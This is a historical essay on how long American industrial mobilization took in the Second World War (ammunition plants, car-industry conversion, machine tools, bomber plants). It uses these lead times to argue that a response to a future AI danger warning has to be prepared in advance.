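# How long American industrial mobilization took in the Second World War, and what it suggests about responding to an AI warning

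## The American starting point in 1940 and how lead times are counted

During the American industrial mobilization of the Second World War, between 1940 and 1945, the United States economy shifted from making cars, appliances and other peacetime goods to making weapons, ships, aircraft and ammunition. By the end of the war the country had made about two thirds of all the weaponry the Allies used, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a study for a Washington defence think tank. Most of it came late, with deliveries of most kinds of munitions peaking only in late 1943 and early 1944, about three and a half years after Germany overran France.

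American mobilization in the Second World War is a test of how long production takes once the threat is plain and money is no longer the limit. It is a favorable case, because the United States had the largest idle industrial capacity in the world and an ocean on either side. The result matters to anyone who expects to act after an AI warning, meaning an incident, test result or forecast that convinces decision-makers that a danger from artificial intelligence needs a fast response. That response would need chips, data centres, electricity, trained people, and working security and monitoring. If these take years to build however much is spent, much of the response has to be in place before the warning.

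### Forces and industry in 1939–40

In 1939 the Army had fewer than 200,000 men, the Navy 125,202 and the Marine Corps fewer than 20,000, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. On manoeuvres that year and the next, soldiers used broomsticks in place of rifles and trucks in place of tanks. In May 1940 the Ordnance Department, the Army branch that bought weapons and ammunition, had just under 12,000 bombs of 500 pounds and about 4,300 of 1,000 pounds. Hacker notes that the Army bought more than 33 million aircraft bombs between July 1940 and August 1945.

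The factories behind these stocks were in similar shape. The Army estimated that the government's own arsenals could supply no more than 5 per cent of its needs in a war, and about 80 per cent of the arsenals' machine tools (the lathes, presses and milling machines that cut and shape metal parts) were more than 18 years old. In July 1940 the whole country could make 12 tons of TNT a day, while a single plant in West Virginia later averaged 125. Private firms had mostly left the business after 1918, as surplus shells from the First World War filled the Army's depots and a Senate committee investigated arms makers for war profiteering. DuPont, which had made 40 per cent of the Allies' smokeless powder in that war, cut munitions to under 2 per cent of its operations.

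The Navy was better off. Congress had voted in 1934 to rebuild the fleet, and half of the warship tonnage available in 1940 had been added since then, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020).

Outside the arms trade, American industry had slack nearly everywhere. The Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third, and in the late 1930s the steel mills made less than half as much as in 1929. Even so, the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods between 1936 and 1938, and its car makers built nearly three million vehicles in 1939. Gropman reports that 5 million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941, after a year and a half of rearmament. For most of that time a new war plant could hire without taking workers from other employers, which would not be possible at full employment. But spare capacity in one industry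 could not always fill a shortage in another. Idle car workers could not make TNT until somebody had built a TNT plant, and the aircraft officials who surveyed industry in 1941 found that machine tools were scarcest.

### M-Day and the 18-month assumption

By 1940 the Army had been thinking about industrial mobilization for twenty years. American troops had fought in France in 1918 largely with French and British weapons, because American factories were still tooling up when the war ended. In 1920 Congress made the assistant secretary of war responsible for planning it, and Industrial Mobilization Plans followed in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939.

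Planners built every mobilization plan except the last around M-Day, or mobilization day, a single date on which the whole economy would switch to war. On or soon after that day, the president would set up a civilian super-agency with wide powers over prices, labour, materials and trade. The planners equated M-Day with a declaration of war and thought it inconceivable that the United States would start mobilizing earlier. Schubert, in a short history of the mobilization for the Army, traces the idea to the summer of 1914, when the European armies mobilized one after another on fixed dates and timetables. He argues that it was convenient for scheduling but left no room for a gradual build-up. The Army's first peacetime plan for raising troops, in 1923, called for 400,000 men on M-Day and 1.3 million four months later, and its drafters simply assumed that production would keep pace.

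The planners of the 1930s allowed about 18 months for industry to mobilize, and William Knudsen, the industrialist Roosevelt put in charge of production in 1940, still gave that figure. The figure had some basis. According to Cancian and colleagues, American firms in the First World War typically took 12 to 18 months to get from a first order for artillery to quantity production. But the planners applied much the same period to an entire economy, including plants that nobody had yet designed. Hacker blames the error partly on the planners, most of whom were officers with little or no experience of manufacturing, and partly on the lack of an agreed war strategy from which to work out what the forces would need. Even this optimistic figure drew scorn in Congress in the spring of 1940, when one senator complained that the Army wanted 18 or 24 months to get ready while wars in Europe were being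 settled in 30 days.

Franklin Roosevelt never used the plan as written. In August 1939 he had a War Resources Board, chaired by Edward Stettinius of United States Steel, review it. The board endorsed most of the plan, but in November he dissolved the board and classified its report. His reasons were largely political. He faced an election in 1940 and a public opposed to joining another European war, and critics were already calling the plan a scheme to drag the country into war and hand the economy to the military. Union leaders and New Deal officials feared for the social legislation of the 1930s, and the board had no member from labour or farming. He also disliked giving that much power to any one administrator. Citing the historian Edward Coffman, Devine (2025) adds in *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* the later and more practical reason that by 1941 almost two years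 of piecemeal mobilization had already gone beyond the proposed solutions.

Historians disagree about the effects of this choice. Gropman thinks it wasted years of administrative effort, since Roosevelt returned to something close to the plan's structure in 1943. Hacker thinks the gradual approach helped, because it let factories start work more than 18 months before Pearl Harbor. Both can be right, because the first plants came early even though central control of materials and priorities came late. Under the original M-Day rule, which allowed no mobilization before a declaration of war, the plants would have waited until December 1941. The 1939 plan had dropped that rule and called for the super-agency as soon as an emergency was in sight.

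Some of the planners' work was still used. More than 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms that the Army had surveyed between the wars, and Army officials later estimated that its studies of how to make particular items had saved at least three months. The Army also placed educational orders, small peacetime contracts that taught civilian firms to make a military item.

### From the call for 50,000 planes to the Office of War Mobilization

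Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, but Washington did little to mobilize for the next eight months. On 10 May 1940 the German army attacked Belgium, the Netherlands and France, and on 16 May Roosevelt asked Congress for $896 million at once and for the capacity to build at least 50,000 aircraft a year. He was asking for factories able to reach that rate, not ordering 50,000 aircraft, and nobody told his production advisers which types to build or how many of each.

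The Munitions Program followed in June, a $6 billion plan to equip 1.2 million men and build factories that could equip four million, with a target date of October 1941. Money came quickly after that, and in July 1940 George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, described the change: "today we have all of the money and no time." Schubert puts Army appropriations at over $8 billion in 1940 and $26 billion in 1941, compared with about half a billion for expansion early in 1939, and says the Army could not absorb the money as fast as it arrived.

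In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let Roosevelt supply Britain, and later the Soviet Union and others, with American arms. The act brought new funds, but allied orders competed with American ones for the same factories. By 1943 allied requirements for ordnance were almost two thirds the size of the Army's own. In July 1941 Roosevelt told the War and Navy Departments to work out what it would take to outproduce the country's potential enemies. Their answer, finished in September and October, became known as the Victory Program. It was the first attempt to compare the needs of a global war with the nation's total resources, and officials soon argued over whether it was feasible. Devine describes a dispute over its authorship, in which one school credits Major Albert Wedemeyer of the Army staff and another finds the real programme in earlier work by the Navy on strategy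 and by the economist Stacey May on materials.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and the Office of War Mobilization in May 1943.

These two were the last in a long line of agencies. In May 1940 Roosevelt had revived the National Defense Advisory Commission, a group of seven advisers from industry, labour, farming and other fields. It had no chairman and no authority, and each member reported to him separately. In January 1941 he set up the Office of Production Management under two heads, Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman, but gave it no control over civilian production. When Leon Henderson, who ran a separate price office, ordered cuts in car output that July, Knudsen's office objected and the president had to settle the dispute. In September he put a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board on top, run by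 Donald Nelson, who was Knudsen's superior there and his subordinate in the Office of Production Management. The War Production Board absorbed both bodies. James Byrnes, at the Office of War Mobilization, was the first person other than Roosevelt with the standing to settle quarrels between the large agencies. Gropman takes the span from the first board in August 1939 to the last in May 1943 as a measure of how inefficient the mobilization was, and believes that output could have gone higher. Even so, builders had finished the main phase of munitions plant construction by the summer of 1942, before the last of these agencies existed.

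### Decision, construction and ramp-up time

Lead time is the time from the decision to obtain something to its delivery in the quantity wanted. It has three parts:

- decision time, which goes on authorizing, funding and contracting;
- construction time, which goes on building and equipping the plant or yard;
- ramp-up time, between a plant's first output and its full rate.

The split matters because a president or a legislature can shorten the first part by acting faster, while the other two depend on builders, tools and workers. Two cases from before Pearl Harbor show how much of the wait can remain after the decision is made. France began ordering American aircraft and engines in 1938 and had the cash to pay for them, but when Germany attacked in May 1940, manufacturers had delivered only a third of the $300 million worth it had ordered. Cancian and colleagues put the usual interval from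 an aircraft's design to quantity production at about two years. According to the Army's history of its wartime logistics, which Hacker cites, there was a similar delay in the peacetime effort as a whole, with production capacity rising only one to two years after Congress had paid for it.

In practice the three parts overlap, since contractors can order tools while the plant is still being built. Each change in requirements also sent some of the work back to the first part, contracting. The acting chief of ordnance protested that the requirements for most items had changed at least seven times in fifteen months, and that he could not create capacity without definite orders.

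Lead time also excludes the time between a warning and the decision to act on it. Eight months passed between the invasion of Poland and the call for 50,000 planes. After an AI warning, any such delay would have to be added to estimates of how long it takes to build things, and officials might spend it arguing over whether the warning was real.

### Where the count begins

The same mobilization looks fast or slow depending on the start date. With November 1943 standing for the late-1943 peak, the intervals are these:

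| Date | Event | Months to November 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland | 50 |
| May 1940 | Call for capacity to build 50,000 planes a year | 42 |
| June 1940 | Munitions Program | 41 |
| March 1941 | Lend-Lease Act | 32 |
| September 1941 | Victory Program | 26 |
| December 1941 | Pearl Harbor | 23 |
| January 1942 | War Production Board | 22 |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | 6 |

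American mobilization took about three and a half years counted from May 1940, or about two from Pearl Harbor. The second figure makes rearmament look faster than it was, because the War Department's contractors had already finished 57 per cent of its new plant construction by the time the United States entered the war. The first figure is too long as a measure of how quickly a determined country can rearm. It includes a year and a half in which car makers were still building civilian cars, the production agencies had little power, and urgency was probably well below its maximum. A country that started from nothing in May 1940 with the powers and mood of 1942 would probably have needed something between the two.

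The end date was also partly a choice, since the United States could have reached an earlier but lower peak. Germany got more arms out of its existing factories, while the United States first spent money and materials on new ones, which delayed output but raised the eventual peak. Hacker calls this an implicit choice of military strategy, because it meant that American forces would not have the weapons to fight at full capacity until late 1943.

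On either count, the 18 months allowed in the 1930s plans was too short. The Victory Program's planners came much closer. In the autumn of 1941 they expected to finish in the spring of 1944, about two and a half years later, at a cost of $150 billion. Unlike the planners of the 1930s, they had an estimate of the forces the war would need and May's figures for the raw materials to equip them.

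## New ammunition plants and converted car factories

The 18 months allowed in the 1930s plans was too short, partly because it left too little time to build or convert factories. Converting a factory means turning an existing civilian plant to war work, which sounds quicker than building a new one because the building, power supply and workers are already there. After 1940 the United States did both, and the choice usually depended on how closely a weapon resembled something American firms already made. Tanks, aircraft and ships used much the same materials and processes as civilian goods, but powder, TNT and loaded shells did not. Hacker reports that the Ordnance Department knew from the First World War that it would need new plants for these.

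### Building the ammunition plants

In July 1940 American plants could make 12 tons of TNT a day and 30 tons of smokeless powder, the propellant that drives a bullet or shell out of the gun. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, said in 1943 that the troops then overseas would have used up all the powder the country had in 1940 in less than a day of fighting. In 1941 the Army still had only 16,000 tons of bombs and 450 million rounds of small-arms ammunition, amounts that American forces later used every two months in France alone.

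Private investors had little reason to build ammunition plants, because orders stop when a war ends. In a 1940 poll, 59 per cent of businessmen were hesitant about entering defence work. The Ordnance Department therefore paid for the plants, kept ownership and hired companies to run them. Its officials regarded these government-owned, contractor-operated plants as new to American industry.

Congress had also shortened the decision time by loosening the buying rules. Bokel and Clark, in *Acquisition in World War II*, describe two changes from the first half of 1940. The Multiple Awards Act of March let the government accept the three lowest bids on a contract, to bring in more firms. The Speed-Up Act of June dropped competitive bidding for some items and let the government pay up to 30 per cent of the price in advance, so contractors could buy land and equipment.

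That summer the Ordnance Department gave DuPont its first contract for one of the new plants, a $26 million smokeless powder works. By the end of 1940 builders had started on 22 plants. By July 1941 the department had signed contracts worth $576 million, and through 1942 it spent about $3 billion on more than 60 plants. The Navy built another ten for more than $150 million.

American contractors took nine months on average to build a shell-loading plant, while the British had never built an ordnance plant in less than a year. *Production Powder Shot Shell*, a Time article from the autumn of 1941, fits the American figure. It lists 63 Army plants planned since June 1940. Work had begun on 53 of them, and 28 were already in production. One in Missouri, begun in December 1940, had opened four months early. The explosives plant at Weldon Spring, near St. Louis, was due to start in November and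 had already been making TNT for two weeks. The main exception was a $93 million small-arms ammunition factory in St. Louis, which labour trouble had delayed.

The nine-month average applies only to loading plants, which fill shells with explosive made elsewhere. Powder and TNT plants are chemical works and harder to build. The late 1941 estimate for the 63 plants was $1.75 billion, a little over half of what the department eventually spent, although part of the increase may have paid for later extensions.

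The Army looked outside the arms trade for companies to run the plants. Quaker Oats, Sherwin-Williams and Procter & Gamble all ran plants that loaded bombs or shells, alongside explosives firms such as Hercules and Atlas. Ordnance officers chose companies mainly for good management and sound finances, and less for experience with explosives. This worked because the country had many experienced factory managers and, in 1940 and 1941, many people looking for work.

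### Why deliveries peaked so late

Nine months of construction accounts for only a small part of the three and a half years between the summer of 1940 and the peak in deliveries. Part of the remaining delay arose because ammunition plants depend on one another. Ammonia plants supplied the raw material for nitric acid, which other plants needed to turn toluene into TNT and cotton into powder. Separate plants made tetryl, a more sensitive explosive that sets off the main charge. Loading plants then put the explosive into metal bodies and fitted fuzes, both made in other factories. A shortage of any of these held up the finished shell. By the end of 1941 the Ordnance Department had at least one plant of every essential type in operation, but together they could produce shells only at a low rate.

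Officials also did not know how much ammunition to make. Armies use it up irregularly, and for the first two years officials relied on guesswork and figures from 1918. The head of the Ordnance Department's Ammunition Division complained that a car company would start ordering equipment and materials 18 to 24 months before announcing a new model, while his division could not. His comparison also shows that car makers, the world's most experienced mass producers, needed that long to prepare a product they already understood.

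Building new factories first also delayed the peak. The government put more than $14 billion into them between 1940 and 1942. Before Pearl Harbor, critics faulted the Army for building powder and loading plants while existing ones could still expand, but after the attack the new plants seemed too few.

Ammunition deliveries did not peak until more than a year after the main phase of plant construction ended in the summer of 1942. Part of that time was needed for new workforces to bring each plant to its full rate and for suppliers to catch up. Lower demand probably also delayed the peak, because American armies did not fight on a large scale until 1943 and 1944, and before then there was less reason to run every plant at full capacity. The industry was therefore probably able to supply a large war before deliveries peaked.

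### What preparation before the war saved

The Army had tried to shorten these times in advance. According to Gropman, its planners had surveyed 30,000 firms by 1940. They could not study everything, so they picked out about 1,200 items that would be hardest to get, and by the end of 1937 they had written more than 700 detailed plans. Each plan gave a manufacturer drawings, inspection procedures, estimates of labour and materials, and a list of the machine tools needed. For some items the Ordnance Department also paid for production studies of how a particular plant would make a particular weapon and where it would run into trouble.

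Educational orders went further, because the firm had to make the item. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up Victory* traces the power to place them to the National Defense Act of 1920, while Bokel and Clark date the programme from the Educational Orders Act of June 1938. The difference matters little in practice, because Congress had refused at least four requests to fund such work before 1938. Some members feared that the orders would favour the chosen firms. After Germany took more territory, Congress became more generous and eventually appropriated some $50 million, which also covered production studies and the purchase and storage of special machinery. That was less than 2 per cent of what the Army later spent on ammunition plants.

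Almost 300 companies received educational orders. Procurement officials estimated that about 85 per cent of the money came back to the Army as finished goods and manufacturing equipment, so training the firms' staff cost only the remaining 15 per cent.

The Army estimated that production studies saved at least three months. Winchester, the gun maker, said its educational order for the M1 rifle, the Army's new standard infantry weapon, had saved it a year in expanding production.

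Winchester took about 21 months to make its first Garand rifle, although it was an established gun maker working in its own factory. According to American Rifleman's *Wartime Winchesters*, the company won a contract for 500 rifles in March 1939, finished the first on 27 December 1940 and delivered the last batch on 12 March 1941. Some of the delay came from the Ordnance Department, which ordered several design changes while Winchester was tooling up, according to American Rifleman's *The Winchester Garand*.

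If Winchester had received its first order in May 1940 and taken as long to fill it, its first rifles would have appeared in February 1942, about fourteen months later than they did. This makes the company's figure of a year plausible. But it assumes that Winchester would have worked no faster on a large order after the fall of France than it did on an order for 500 in 1939. With more urgency it would probably have made up some of the difference, in which case the true saving would be less than a year. The early order moved the slow part of the work, tooling up and correcting the design, to a time when delay did little harm, without making the work itself shorter. Larger orders had reached Winchester before it finished the first 500, and by June 1945 it had made 520,492 rifles.

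The three-month figure is harder to judge. It comes from officials of the service that had paid for the studies, and nobody could compare matched items with and without a study. It is best treated as a rough opinion that the studies helped somewhat. Neither figure can be applied to mobilization as a whole, because the Army studied the items it expected to be hardest, and only about one in a hundred of the firms it had surveyed received educational orders. Saving time on one item also helps less if another part of the same weapon arrives late.

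### Why car makers kept building cars

The largest unused opportunity to prepare was in Detroit. The car industry employed one American in twenty, directly or indirectly, and was as large as the entire industry of most countries. Yet the Roosevelt administration did not stop civilian car production until February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor and 21 months after the call for 50,000 planes.

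Until then, nobody with the power to stop car production had wanted to. Knudsen's office had resisted even a partial cut in July 1941. Carmakers didn't want to stop because rising wages from rearmament meant more people could afford a new car, and a company that stopped early would have lost customers to its rivals.

Donald Nelson, by then chairman of the War Production Board, told a conference of trade-press editors on 13 February 1942 that the country had "wasted the golden months" in which it could have expanded steel, copper and chemicals (transcript in the War Production Board's *Converting Industry*, 1942). He blamed managers who feared being left with too much capacity after the war. He also complained that large contractors had been lazy about subcontracting, and that owners of idle machines waited for the government to find work for them.

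There is reason to discount some of Nelson's account, since he had held senior production posts during the months he was describing and wanted to stir up his audience. Managers who feared overcapacity could point to the slump after 1918. A car maker that stopped its lines in 1941 without a war contract would have had thousands of workers with nothing to do. Industry's caution and the government's slowness in placing definite orders reinforced each other. The order to stop making cars resolved this by applying to every company at once, so that none lost ground to a competitor.

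By the time of the conference, conversion was also the only quick choice left. Paul Wooton, the editors' representative, told them that the country could build only a limited number of new plants, so existing ones would have to turn to war work. Nelson explained that he wanted weapons in the remaining ten months of 1942 and did not think there was time to install much new machinery and get it into mass production. He looked first to getting more out of machines already on war work, and second to taking over machines still making something else.

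### What stopping car production released

The end of car production freed tens of thousands of subcontractors, which were most useful for making metal parts. Car manufacturers made almost 90 per cent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped. Firms in other trades also converted to war production, such as International Silver, a Connecticut tableware maker that produced bazooka parts and bomb casings. The Ordnance Department had been looking for such firms since before Pearl Harbor. In 1941 it sent special trains around the country with sample weapon parts to show owners of small factories what they might make.

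Factories converted most easily to small parts. Wooton's examples included a maker of orange squeezers that had switched to gauges and a maker of hair curlers that had switched to clamps for aircraft. Jobs like these need a new die or a new setting on a machine the firm already owns.

People in the car industry disagreed about how many of its tools could make complete weapons. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed using the industry's spare capacity to build fighter aircraft. The companies replied that only a small share of their tools could do aircraft work, but after Pearl Harbor they put a much larger share to war use. Each side was partly right, because many car tools did a single operation on a single part, such as boring the cylinders of one engine, and were of little use for anything else, while ordinary presses, lathes and grinders could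 do new work with new fittings. No single percentage describes the whole industry, because the share depends on whether a press with new dies counts as reused and on what each firm switched to making. A firm making trucks for the Army kept far more of its equipment than one changing over to aircraft engines.

The time a converted plant needed varied in the same way. A plant could be making clamps or bomb casings within months. It is clear only that the industry as a whole took no more than 21 months, the time from the end of car production to the peak of munitions output in November 1943.

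### The Detroit Tank Arsenal

The car industry's best-known early war plant was newly built rather than converted. In June 1940 Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, asked Chrysler to make tanks, and the company agreed although it had never built one. The contract, signed that August, covered 1,000 tanks and a government-owned plant on open land at Warren, north of Detroit. Within weeks, because of the fighting in France, the Army replaced the tank it had ordered with one carrying a heavier gun. Chrysler's engineers then had to plan the plant while the Army was still designing the new tank.

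Construction began in September 1940. The company completed its first tank in April 1941, eight months after the contract, and began regular production that summer. In 1942 the plant switched to a better tank, the Sherman, and its monthly output peaked that December, 28 months after the contract and 20 months after the first tank. The building went up quickly, but reaching the full rate took much longer, partly because of the change of model.

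Chrysler's tank plant had its own building and tools, so it was in regular production before Pearl Harbor, while Chrysler was still making cars. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run was also a new building. The car industry contributed mainly managers, engineers and suppliers to both. The February 1942 order to stop making cars mattered more to the supply of parts than to these plants. A medium tank had about 4,500 parts, according to Defense Media Network, and Chrysler could not make them all under one roof.

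Chrysler produced its first tank eight months after starting from bare ground, while Winchester needed 21 months to produce a rifle in an existing factory. The comparison suggests that an existing building saves less time than one might expect when a firm still has to obtain new tools and learn to use them. It does not show that building is quicker than converting, because the tank plant had far more money and urgency behind it.

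### From machine-tool shortage to surplus

Every new plant and most converted ones needed machine tools before they could make anything. A tank maker has to cut gears, bore turret rings and drill armour thousands of times, all to close tolerances. It also needs fixtures to hold the parts and gauges to check them, and toolmakers cut these on the same kinds of machine. The companies that built machine tools needed them too, so some of their first output had to go into making more. When thousands of factories ordered at once, the wait for tools determined when many of them could start.

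The machine tool industry was small and depended on skilled machinists. After 1918, the government's surplus tools had flooded the market and ruined sales for years, so most managers were reluctant to build new factories for a boom that might end the same way. The Army had bought a few tools early. In 1938 Congress paid for specialized equipment that the mobilization plans had identified for munitions, and some educational orders left firms with machines they could use later. These purchases were very small compared with those that followed.

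Toolmakers ran more shifts, trained new workers, gave simpler parts to outside shops and cut the number of models they offered. From 1941 the government took on much of the risk by placing pool orders, in which it ordered standard machines before any particular factory had asked for them and promised to buy whatever the factories did not take. This let toolmakers expand without waiting for each arms contractor to finish its plans. The dollar value of their output rose roughly sixfold between 1939 and 1942.

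Even so, customers waited months for common machines and more than a year for the scarcest types. These delays fit Nelson's judgment in February 1942 that the ten months left in the year were too short to install much new machinery and start mass production. If he was right, a factory still waiting to order its tools would contribute little before 1943. Priority ratings, the government grades that determined which orders suppliers filled first, could move one factory up the queue only by moving another down.

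The shortage ended quickly. A factory needs most of its machine tools when it is first equipped or enlarged, and can then use them for years. Toolmakers' sales therefore depended on how fast arms production was growing rather than on its size. Their output peaked at the end of 1942, nearly a year before munitions output did. By the middle of 1943 most war plants had their machines, new orders had collapsed, and some toolmakers were using spare capacity to make weapon parts.

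## Bombers: plant expansion, Willow Run and the B-29

Aircraft makers competed with arms factories for the same scarce machine tools, and in 1940 they bought more of them than the car industry for the first time. Aircraft became the largest munitions programme of the war, at about $45 billion out of $183 billion, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army's air arm. The historians also worked out when companies signed contracts and when plants delivered their first planes and reached full operation, which shows where most of the time went.

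| Year | Military aircraft | Heavy bombers | Airframe weight (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 25 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 313 | 90 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2,576 | 315 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 9,485 | 759 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 16,045 | 1,101 |

Airframe weight, roughly the weight of a plane without its engines, measures the work done better than the number of planes does, because a heavy bomber took many times the labour of a trainer. About 40 per cent of the planes delivered between July 1940 and the end of 1942 were trainers, since the Army had to teach crews to fly before it could use bombers. Output in 1944 was 16 times that of 1940 by number of planes and 45 times by weight.

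The 50,000 planes Roosevelt called for in May 1940 were about as many as American factories had built since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, from The Army Air Forces in World War II. Within weeks, Knudsen warned that building them would take two and a half years. Counting from July 1940, factories reached that total in the second half of 1942, so his estimate was off by only a few months. The official schedules were much too optimistic. In July 1940 American and British officials agreed on a target of 12,899 military planes by the following April, but factories built 6,933. Monthly output peaked at 9,113 planes in March 1944, 46 months after Roosevelt's call and four months after munitions output as a whole peaked.

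### Foreign orders before May 1940

In 1938 American factories built fewer than 4,000 aircraft, including civilian ones. An order for fifty planes counted as large, and skilled mechanics assembled each plane in place, adjusting the parts until they fit.

French and British orders began to change this before the American government did. France's orders came too late to save it, but they paid for factory space that stayed in the United States. By September 1939 the two countries had ordered more than 1,500 planes, mostly trainers and older types. American neutrality law barred arms shipments to countries at war until November, when Congress let them buy weapons for cash and carry them in their own ships. In March 1940 Roosevelt agreed to sell Britain and France the newest models, including the B-17 and B-24 heavy bombers, and they agreed to share reports of how the planes did in combat. In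 April and May they ordered about 6,000 combat planes. Britain took over the French orders in June, and by autumn its placed and planned orders totaled more than 14,000 planes.

*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, from The Army Air Forces in World War II, reports that Britain and France had committed $123 million to enlarging American aircraft plants by February 1941, $72 million of it before July 1940. Their orders raised engine capacity about fourfold, mostly before the American rearmament programme began in June 1940. It suggests that this brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year.

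They give no calculation for the year, and it is probably an upper limit. The Anglo-French money added about 6.3 million square feet of floor space at the main aircraft companies. That was a quarter of the industry's floor space at the start of 1941 but less than 4 per cent of the total at the end of 1943, so the orders must have done more for output in 1941 and 1942 than for the peak. Their effect on the peak would have come indirectly, through engine makers and managers who had already learned to expand. Stimson, the secretary of war, made a stronger claim in February 1941, saying that without the foreign orders the country would have had only a small fraction of its existing aircraft plants. But he was writing to the Democratic leader in the Senate while Congress was debating Lend-Lease, and he had a strong reason to show that arming Britain had paid off.

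The foreign orders also delayed American squadrons. The Air Corps, as the Army's air arm was called until June 1941, had agreed to let the British receive many of the newest types first. At the end of March 1941 its striking force had 543 combat aircraft, of which the Army considered only 38 fit for combat.

Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, had wanted the American government to start earlier too. On 6 September 1939, days after Germany invaded Poland, he recommended that it build 20 aircraft factories, which would together cost $140 million and be able to make 24,000 planes a year. The government did not build them. Aircraft companies feared new competitors, so they disliked any plan for government-owned factories and opposed educational orders for car makers. The War Department deferred to them until 1940.

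Arnold's price was much too low, since one engine plant in Chicago later cost $173 million with its tools. Even so, eight months was a lot to lose. New aircraft assembly plants took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to full operation. At that pace, plants begun in September 1939 would have reached full operation in the spring of 1942, whereas most of the wartime plants did so during 1943. The earlier plants would probably have taken longer than the average, because they would have had less money and lower priority in peacetime.

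### The contract standoff in the summer of 1940

By the middle of June 1940 the Air Corps expected funding and had officers ready to negotiate contracts. But on 28 June Congress lowered the maximum profit on government aircraft contracts from 12 per cent of cost to 8 per cent, and the manufacturers refused to sign.

The companies objected even more strongly to the tax rules for new factories. Under existing law, they said, a company would need 16 to 20 years to write off the cost of a plant. On a $10 million factory, that meant deducting about half a million dollars a year from taxable profits. They wanted to write it off over five years, or $2 million a year, because the emergency might end quickly and leave them with buildings that nobody needed. The fear was reasonable, since the country was not at war and most of these firms had barely survived the interwar years. Roosevelt and the armed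 services thought the request fair and asked Congress to grant it.

Congress debated the profit limit and the five-year write-off all summer. Seven weeks after Congress had appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. In the hundred days to 20 August the government ordered only 343 combat aircraft. To much of the public, the industry seemed to be on strike against its own government during the Battle of Britain. Early in October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the write-off. By the end of that month the Air Corps had placed contracts for the planes Congress had funded, although some manufacturers with profitable British orders were still in no hurry to take American ones.

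The quarrel delayed contracts by a little over three months. It probably delayed production by less, because some work went ahead without contracts. At the end of July the major companies agreed to start enlarging their plants, and on 15 August the War Department authorized them to buy tools, fixtures and materials, which cost more than the buildings and took longer to get.

The tax change attracted less private money than its supporters had hoped. Many companies and banks would not take even the remaining risk, so the government usually paid for a plant itself and leased it to a company, mostly through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of its lending agency. By February 1941 federal money for new aircraft plants was almost ten times the private investment. Over the whole war the government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in these plants. It could have decided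 to pay for the plants in June 1940, as the Ordnance Department did with its ammunition plants that summer, and avoided much of the argument over write-offs. But in June officials still expected private investors to finance a good part of the expansion.

### New bomber plants and the first year of war

The bomber programme went through its own decision stage after the standoff ended. Early in September 1940 Arnold asked for two new bomber plants and a fighter plant. Roosevelt doubted at first that four-engine bombers should be mass-produced, but on 16 November he approved a programme of 3,600 bombers a year, a third of them four-engine types. Officials planned to assemble them at Omaha and Tulsa, because the War Department wanted new plants at least 200 miles from the borders. In December they found that two plants were not enough and added Kansas City and Fort Worth. The government signed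 the construction contracts in February and March 1941, about six months after Arnold's request.

Companies shared the work in pools. Ford would make sets of finished B-24 parts near Detroit. Consolidated, which had designed the plane, would assemble half of the sets at Fort Worth, and Douglas would assemble the rest at Tulsa. Other car makers would supply the medium-bomber plants at Omaha and Kansas City. In May 1941, partly at British urging, Roosevelt accepted a goal of 500 heavy bombers a month. Few of the new plants were finished and some had not been started, so planners could enlarge them by revising the drawings.

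On 7 December 1941 no combat-aircraft plant authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. The Army put construction on a 24-hour schedule the day after Pearl Harbor and paid the extra cost. For the first year of the war it depended on older factories, many of which the companies had enlarged with British, French and early American money. Twelve pre-war plants, with their extensions, made more than half of all airframe weight between 1940 and 1944, while the new assembly plants made about 35 per cent.

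The Army Air Forces in World War II gives these average times for plants working on aircraft:

| Task | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| Build a new assembly plant | 31 (18 to the first acceptable plane) |
| Switch an aircraft plant to a different model | 28 |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 |
| Turn a car-engine factory over to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Enlarge an aircraft plant already in production | 21 |

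On average, a new assembly plant produced its first plane a year and a half after construction began and reached its full rate 13 months later. These figures exclude the months officials spent choosing sites and companies. The four bomber plants contracted early in 1941 fit this 31-month average, reaching full operation in the autumn of 1943.

The figures for engines surprised the Army's experts, who had expected assembly plants to be quicker. Converting a car-engine factory saved no time over building a new one, because the special machinery took about as long to make as the factory took to build. Packard agreed in 1940 to make the British Rolls-Royce Merlin engine, after Henry Ford refused to build partly for Britain, and used an empty plant of its own. Car firms eventually made more than half of American aircraft engines, and in 1940 and 1941 most of these firms used new buildings rather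 than their car lines.

Enlarging a working plant took ten months less than building a new one, presumably because the existing plant already had managers and trained workers. Companies therefore preferred to enlarge their plants, while the government pressed for new ones inland. Enlarging was the better choice if the aim was to have planes in 1942. But by 1943 Los Angeles and Seattle could not have housed and staffed the whole programme. By mid-1944 almost half the main contractors' workforce was in the interior, compared with 6 per cent two years earlier.

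### Buildings without full output

In December 1942 Arnold told his staff that the plants at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City and Fort Worth were working at 20 per cent of capacity or less. By then the aircraft industry had enough floor space, finished or under way, to meet its goals, and most companies had their tools, but deliveries were still behind schedule.

Late deliveries of tools caused some of the delay. The Omaha plant was due to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half of them. Tulsa and Fort Worth also relied on sets of parts from Ford, whose own plant was only just starting production, so Ford's delay probably caused part of their idle space.

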